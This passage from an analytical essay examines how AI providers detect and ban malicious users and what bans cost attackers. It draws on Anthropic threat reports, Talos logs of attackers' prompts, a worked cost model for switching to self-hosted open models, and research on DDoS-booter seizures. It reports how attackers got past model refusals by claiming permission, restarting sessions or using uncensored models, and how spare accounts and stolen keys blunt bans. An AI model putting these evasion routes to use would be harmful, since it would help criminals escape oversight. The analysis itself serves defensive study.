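Guru and colleagues also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, adding up points for the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of users at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The score draws partly on Anthropic's classifiers, so a change in the classifiers could raise it even if users' behavior didn't change. The techniques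 Claude helped with changed much less than the scores. The median user got help with 16 techniques in both halves of the year, and one of the clearer increases, in searching for accounts inside a victim's network, was only 8.9%. Some of the rise in risk is probably real, but it is hard to say how much.

The researchers chose these accounts because there was enough detail to analyse them, so users whom Anthropic banned after a prompt or two are probably missing. The sample is also a tiny fraction of the about 2.14 million bans that Anthropic (2025) and Anthropic (2026) together report for 2025, which is roughly 2,600 for every account in the study. Most of those bans presumably had nothing to do with hacking, but the totals don't separate hacking from other violations.

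Anthropic's data also excludes attackers who never used Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that the data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing, because they may use open models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

Anthropic also selects which cases to publish, and says those in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. The missing operations distort any estimate of how long operations last, in both directions. The report can't include operations that Anthropic never noticed, some of which may have run for a very long time. It also leaves out most of the shortest operations, because an account that Anthropic closed within minutes rarely makes an interesting case study.

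### Logs from attackers' own machines

Coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex log the user's prompts on the user's own computer. *Keep going, bro. You’ve got this!* (Biasini, 2026) describes logs that Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, collected from attackers' machines. The attackers had exposed them online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Unlike Anthropic's data, the logs cover several companies' models and can include people no provider has caught.

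Refusals did little to stop these users. Many got past them just by saying they had permission to do the work, and others started a new session partway through a task. After one model refused, a user switched to an uncensored version, which did the job. Another model objected to helping someone who ran DDoS attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic, but the user had already built the tools.

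The user's skill made a large difference. Experts built sophisticated tools, while novices produced working malware that they could do little to improve. A French-speaking hacker, whom Talos judged to be a novice or intermediate programmer, used AI to scan 9,180 computers for a known flaw and collected passwords and source code from 54 of them (about 0.6%), which is still a lot of victims for someone without much expertise.

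Anthropic's findings seem to be the opposite of Talos's, but the two may differ because they measured different things. In Anthropic's data, technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. But Anthropic's score rises when the model does more of the work, and a novice may need more of it done. Talos judged the quality of the results, and an unskilled attacker can get a lot of help from a model and still end up with a poor tool.

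The Talos sample has its own bias. Everyone in it was careless enough to expose their files, so it probably contains too many novices and too few professionals. It also includes many people looking for software flaws, sometimes to claim the rewards companies offer for reporting them. Some of that work may have been legitimate, in which case helping with it wasn't a failure by the model.

### Why there is no detection rate

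A provider's detection rate is the share of its malicious users that it catches. Anthropic knows how many it caught, but it can't calculate the rate without knowing how many it missed. Talos found people whom providers may have missed, but a log on an attacker's computer doesn't normally show whether a classifier had flagged the account or an investigator was watching it. The weak refusals Talos found are therefore not evidence of weak monitoring.

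Researchers could estimate the detection rate by combining the two kinds of data. Suppose Talos identified 50 attackers who had used Claude, and Anthropic's records showed that it had already banned 20 of them. The estimated detection rate would be 40%. That would be better than having no estimate, but the true rate would probably be lower, because people who leave their servers open are likely to be careless with their accounts too, which makes them easier to detect.

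In at least one case, outsiders made an attack public before the provider did. Engadget's *Hacker used Anthropic's Claude chatbot to attack multiple government agencies in Mexico* describes a campaign that began in December 2025 and lasted about a month. The company Gambit Security revealed it. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts. It isn't clear whether Anthropic had noticed anything earlier.

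### What an attacker loses

A new account restores some of what a ban takes away, but not all of it.

| Loss | Does a new account restore it? |
|---|---|
| Access to the model | Yes, until the provider recognises the attacker again |
| Money | No, but the operation can start earning again |
| Saved context | Only if the attacker kept a copy |
| Time | No |
| Skill the attacker lacks | Yes, if the new account reaches an equally capable model |
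| Secrecy | No |

A ban usually costs an attacker little money directly, just any unused credit and the price of another account. Attackers who use stolen keys avoid even those costs, and Axios reports that some people in the Talos logs appeared to be using companies' accounts and keys without permission. An operation that earns money every day probably loses more from the interruption than from replacing the account.

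Saved context means the instructions, notes and past conversations that let a model pick up where it left off. Conversations on a provider's website are lost with the account, but coding agents keep much of this material on the user's computer, where it would survive a ban. The logs that Talos collected are an example. In August 2025, Anthropic described an extortionist who kept a file of standing instructions for Claude Code, including a cover story and rules for choosing targets. The security company Trend Micro studied another attacker who had an AI summarise the setup of a control server in two pages of plain English, which would also survive a ban.

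A ban takes skill away mainly from novices such as the British ransomware seller, who could hire help instead. Since January 2026, researchers at the security company Sophos have seen more offers on criminal forums to hire or work with specialists in using AI. But a specialist costs money, and the novice has to trust another criminal.

Loss of secrecy is the only loss that may grow after the ban. The provider still has the attacker's prompts, payment details and network addresses, and it can compare them with new accounts or give them to the police. How much this worries an attacker depends on whether the police act on this information.

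### Provider logs in criminal cases

Between July and December 2025, Anthropic received two government demands for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts in total, and provided data in response to both. It also received 20 demands for account details such as names and email addresses, and provided data in response to seven. It had received no demands of either kind in the first half of the year.

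These numbers are very small for a company that banned 1.45 million accounts in the same six months. They don't show which crimes the authorities were investigating. They also exclude national security demands, which Anthropic reports separately after a year's delay, and information that Anthropic volunteers, as it says it does with some threat intelligence. But if bans often led to prosecutions, prosecutors would probably have asked for many more conversations.

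The clearest case of a provider's monitoring leading to an arrest involved one man's conversations with ChatGPT, not a misuse pipeline. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* ("US man who told ChatGPT of murder plan arrested after OpenAI report") (박, 2026) describes a Florida man who repeatedly told ChatGPT in March 2026 that he planned to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI detected the conversations, reviewed them and told the FBI, which passed the information to local police. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

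In hacking cases, it is harder to tell whether the evidence came from the provider. Information Age's *Sydney man allegedly used ChatGPT in court data breach* (2026) reports on a man who has pleaded not guilty to illegally accessing almost 9,000 documents on a court website. Prosecutors allege that ChatGPT wrote his download scripts, and they want to use his conversations with it as evidence. Those conversations may have come from two laptops that police seized while searching a home.

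A US Department of Justice indictment accuses two men of deleting a former employer's databases, using an AI tool for help when they didn't know the right commands. Investigators could have learned about their use of the tool from the company that ran it, the men's devices or a witness. Chatbot records are becoming more common in court. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article about "a growing number of Americans" whose private conversations have been revealed there.

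When police already have a suspect's computer, the provider's records may add little. The records are more useful when police don't know who the suspect is, because payment details or a network address might identify them. Police have to act quickly, since providers may delete unflagged logs after about a month. In the second half of 2025, governments asked Anthropic to preserve data from 29 accounts while they obtained the legal orders to see it.

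### When it pays to switch

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates how an account's lifetime affects an attacker's choice between replacing the account and self-hosting an open-weight model.

Suppose an operation earns 1,000 a day when its model is working at full capacity. Each ban costs 500 and stops the work for two days. If an account lasts *L* days, the operation earns 1,000*L* − 500 over *L* + 2 days, so its average daily income is

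(1,000*L* − 500) / (*L* + 2).

Self-hosting costs 100 a day, and there are no bans. If the open model is a fraction *p* as productive as the hosted one, the operation makes 1,000*p* − 100 a day. Switching pays when that is more than the average daily income from the hosted model with bans.

| Account lasts | Average daily income with bans | Productivity the open model needs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 2,500 / 5 = 500 | 60% |
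| 10 days | 9,500 / 12 = 792 | 89% |
| 20 days | 19,500 / 22 = 886 | 99% |
| 30 days | 29,500 / 32 = 922 | 102% |

If accounts last longer than 23 days, switching to a self-hosted open model isn't worthwhile for an attacker, even when that model is just as good. Faster bans make self-hosting more attractive, so a provider that gets better at catching attackers may also push more of them to models it can't monitor.

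Most of the loss from a ban comes from the interruption. With three-day accounts, each ban costs 2,000 in missed income and 500 in direct expenses. An operator who keeps a spare account ready avoids the missed income, so the open model then has to be 93% as productive as the provider's model, instead of 60%. Keeping spare accounts, as several operators in Anthropic's cases did, can be a good alternative to self-hosting.

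The open model's actual productivity depends on the task. For rewriting news stories, it may be close to 100% of the stronger model's. In the earlier example of a 30-step attack without retries, the weaker model completed fewer than 40% as many attacks as the stronger one, which is too few to justify switching even if accounts last only three days.

If the unit is dollars, a cost of 100 a day is also too low for the largest open-weight models. Renting eight data-centre chips around the clock costs about $400 a day at the cheapest rate mentioned earlier. At that price, if accounts last three days, the open model would have to be 90% as productive for switching to be worthwhile. If accounts last 20 days, switching would never be worthwhile.

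The calculation leaves out the risk of being identified, which could change the answer a lot. If each ban carries a 1% chance of arrest and the operator would pay 100,000 to avoid arrest, the expected cost of a ban rises by 1,000. The open model then needs to be only 94% as productive when accounts last 20 days, or 40% when they last three days. This added cost matters to a criminal living in a country with cooperative police, but a state spy who doesn't fear arrest could ignore it.

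There is little evidence about how long accounts last. The ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, and the Chinese espionage group GTG-1002 had up to 24 days between its first confirmed attack and its last ban. If those periods were typical, few attackers would gain financially from self-hosting, which would fit how few clear cases of it there are. But both figures come from published case studies, which leave out the shortest and longest operations.

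### Police seizures of DDoS-for-hire sites

Researchers have much better measurements of what happened when police shut down DDoS-for-hire sites, another kind of criminal service. These sites, also called booters, let people with little technical skill knock others offline for a few dollars a month. American, British and Dutch police seized many of the largest ones in December 2022 and more in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracked the results using visits to the seized sites and four separate sets of attack records.

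| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11 |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | Fell 20–40%, for six weeks at most | No clear effect |

Even the 20–40% may be too high, because the number of attacks often drops around Christmas. Two of the four sets of records also showed a significant drop in December 2021, when there were no seizures.

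The sites that came back used similar names but had 80–90% fewer visitors than the originals. The number of attacks recovered anyway, apparently because new booters opened and customers found other ways to attack. The two largest booters, which reported more than half of all attacks, had survived both rounds of seizures.

Nine of the 11 services that police seized in May had already come back once. Their owners were presumably more committed than those who had quit, and some had become very fast at setting up a new site. Similarly, the first bans on AI accounts may remove the people who weren't very determined and leave those who know how to get another account.

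The comparison with booter seizures fails in several ways. A revived booter has to advertise its new address, which is probably why the revived sites lost so many customers. The Bangladeshi propagandist had no customers to win back and only needed to connect a script to the next account. Seizing a booter is more like shutting down a reseller of AI access, such as the website that Microsoft seized from Storm-2139, than like banning one user.

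Besides seizing websites, the police arrested several people, bought search advertisements warning that DDoS attacks are illegal, and ran fake booters to make customers distrust the real ones. Vu and colleagues found that members of a large hacking forum became more worried about arrest, and a few booter owners put their code up for sale. An account ban alone is much less threatening.

The effect of an account ban is also harder to measure. Vu and colleagues could count attacks using decoy servers that neither the police nor the booters controlled. Nobody can count AI-assisted attacks this way, because people usually can't tell from a phishing email or a piece of malware which model helped write it. Anthropic can publish the number of accounts it bans, but has no independent count of attacks to show whether attacks fell afterwards.
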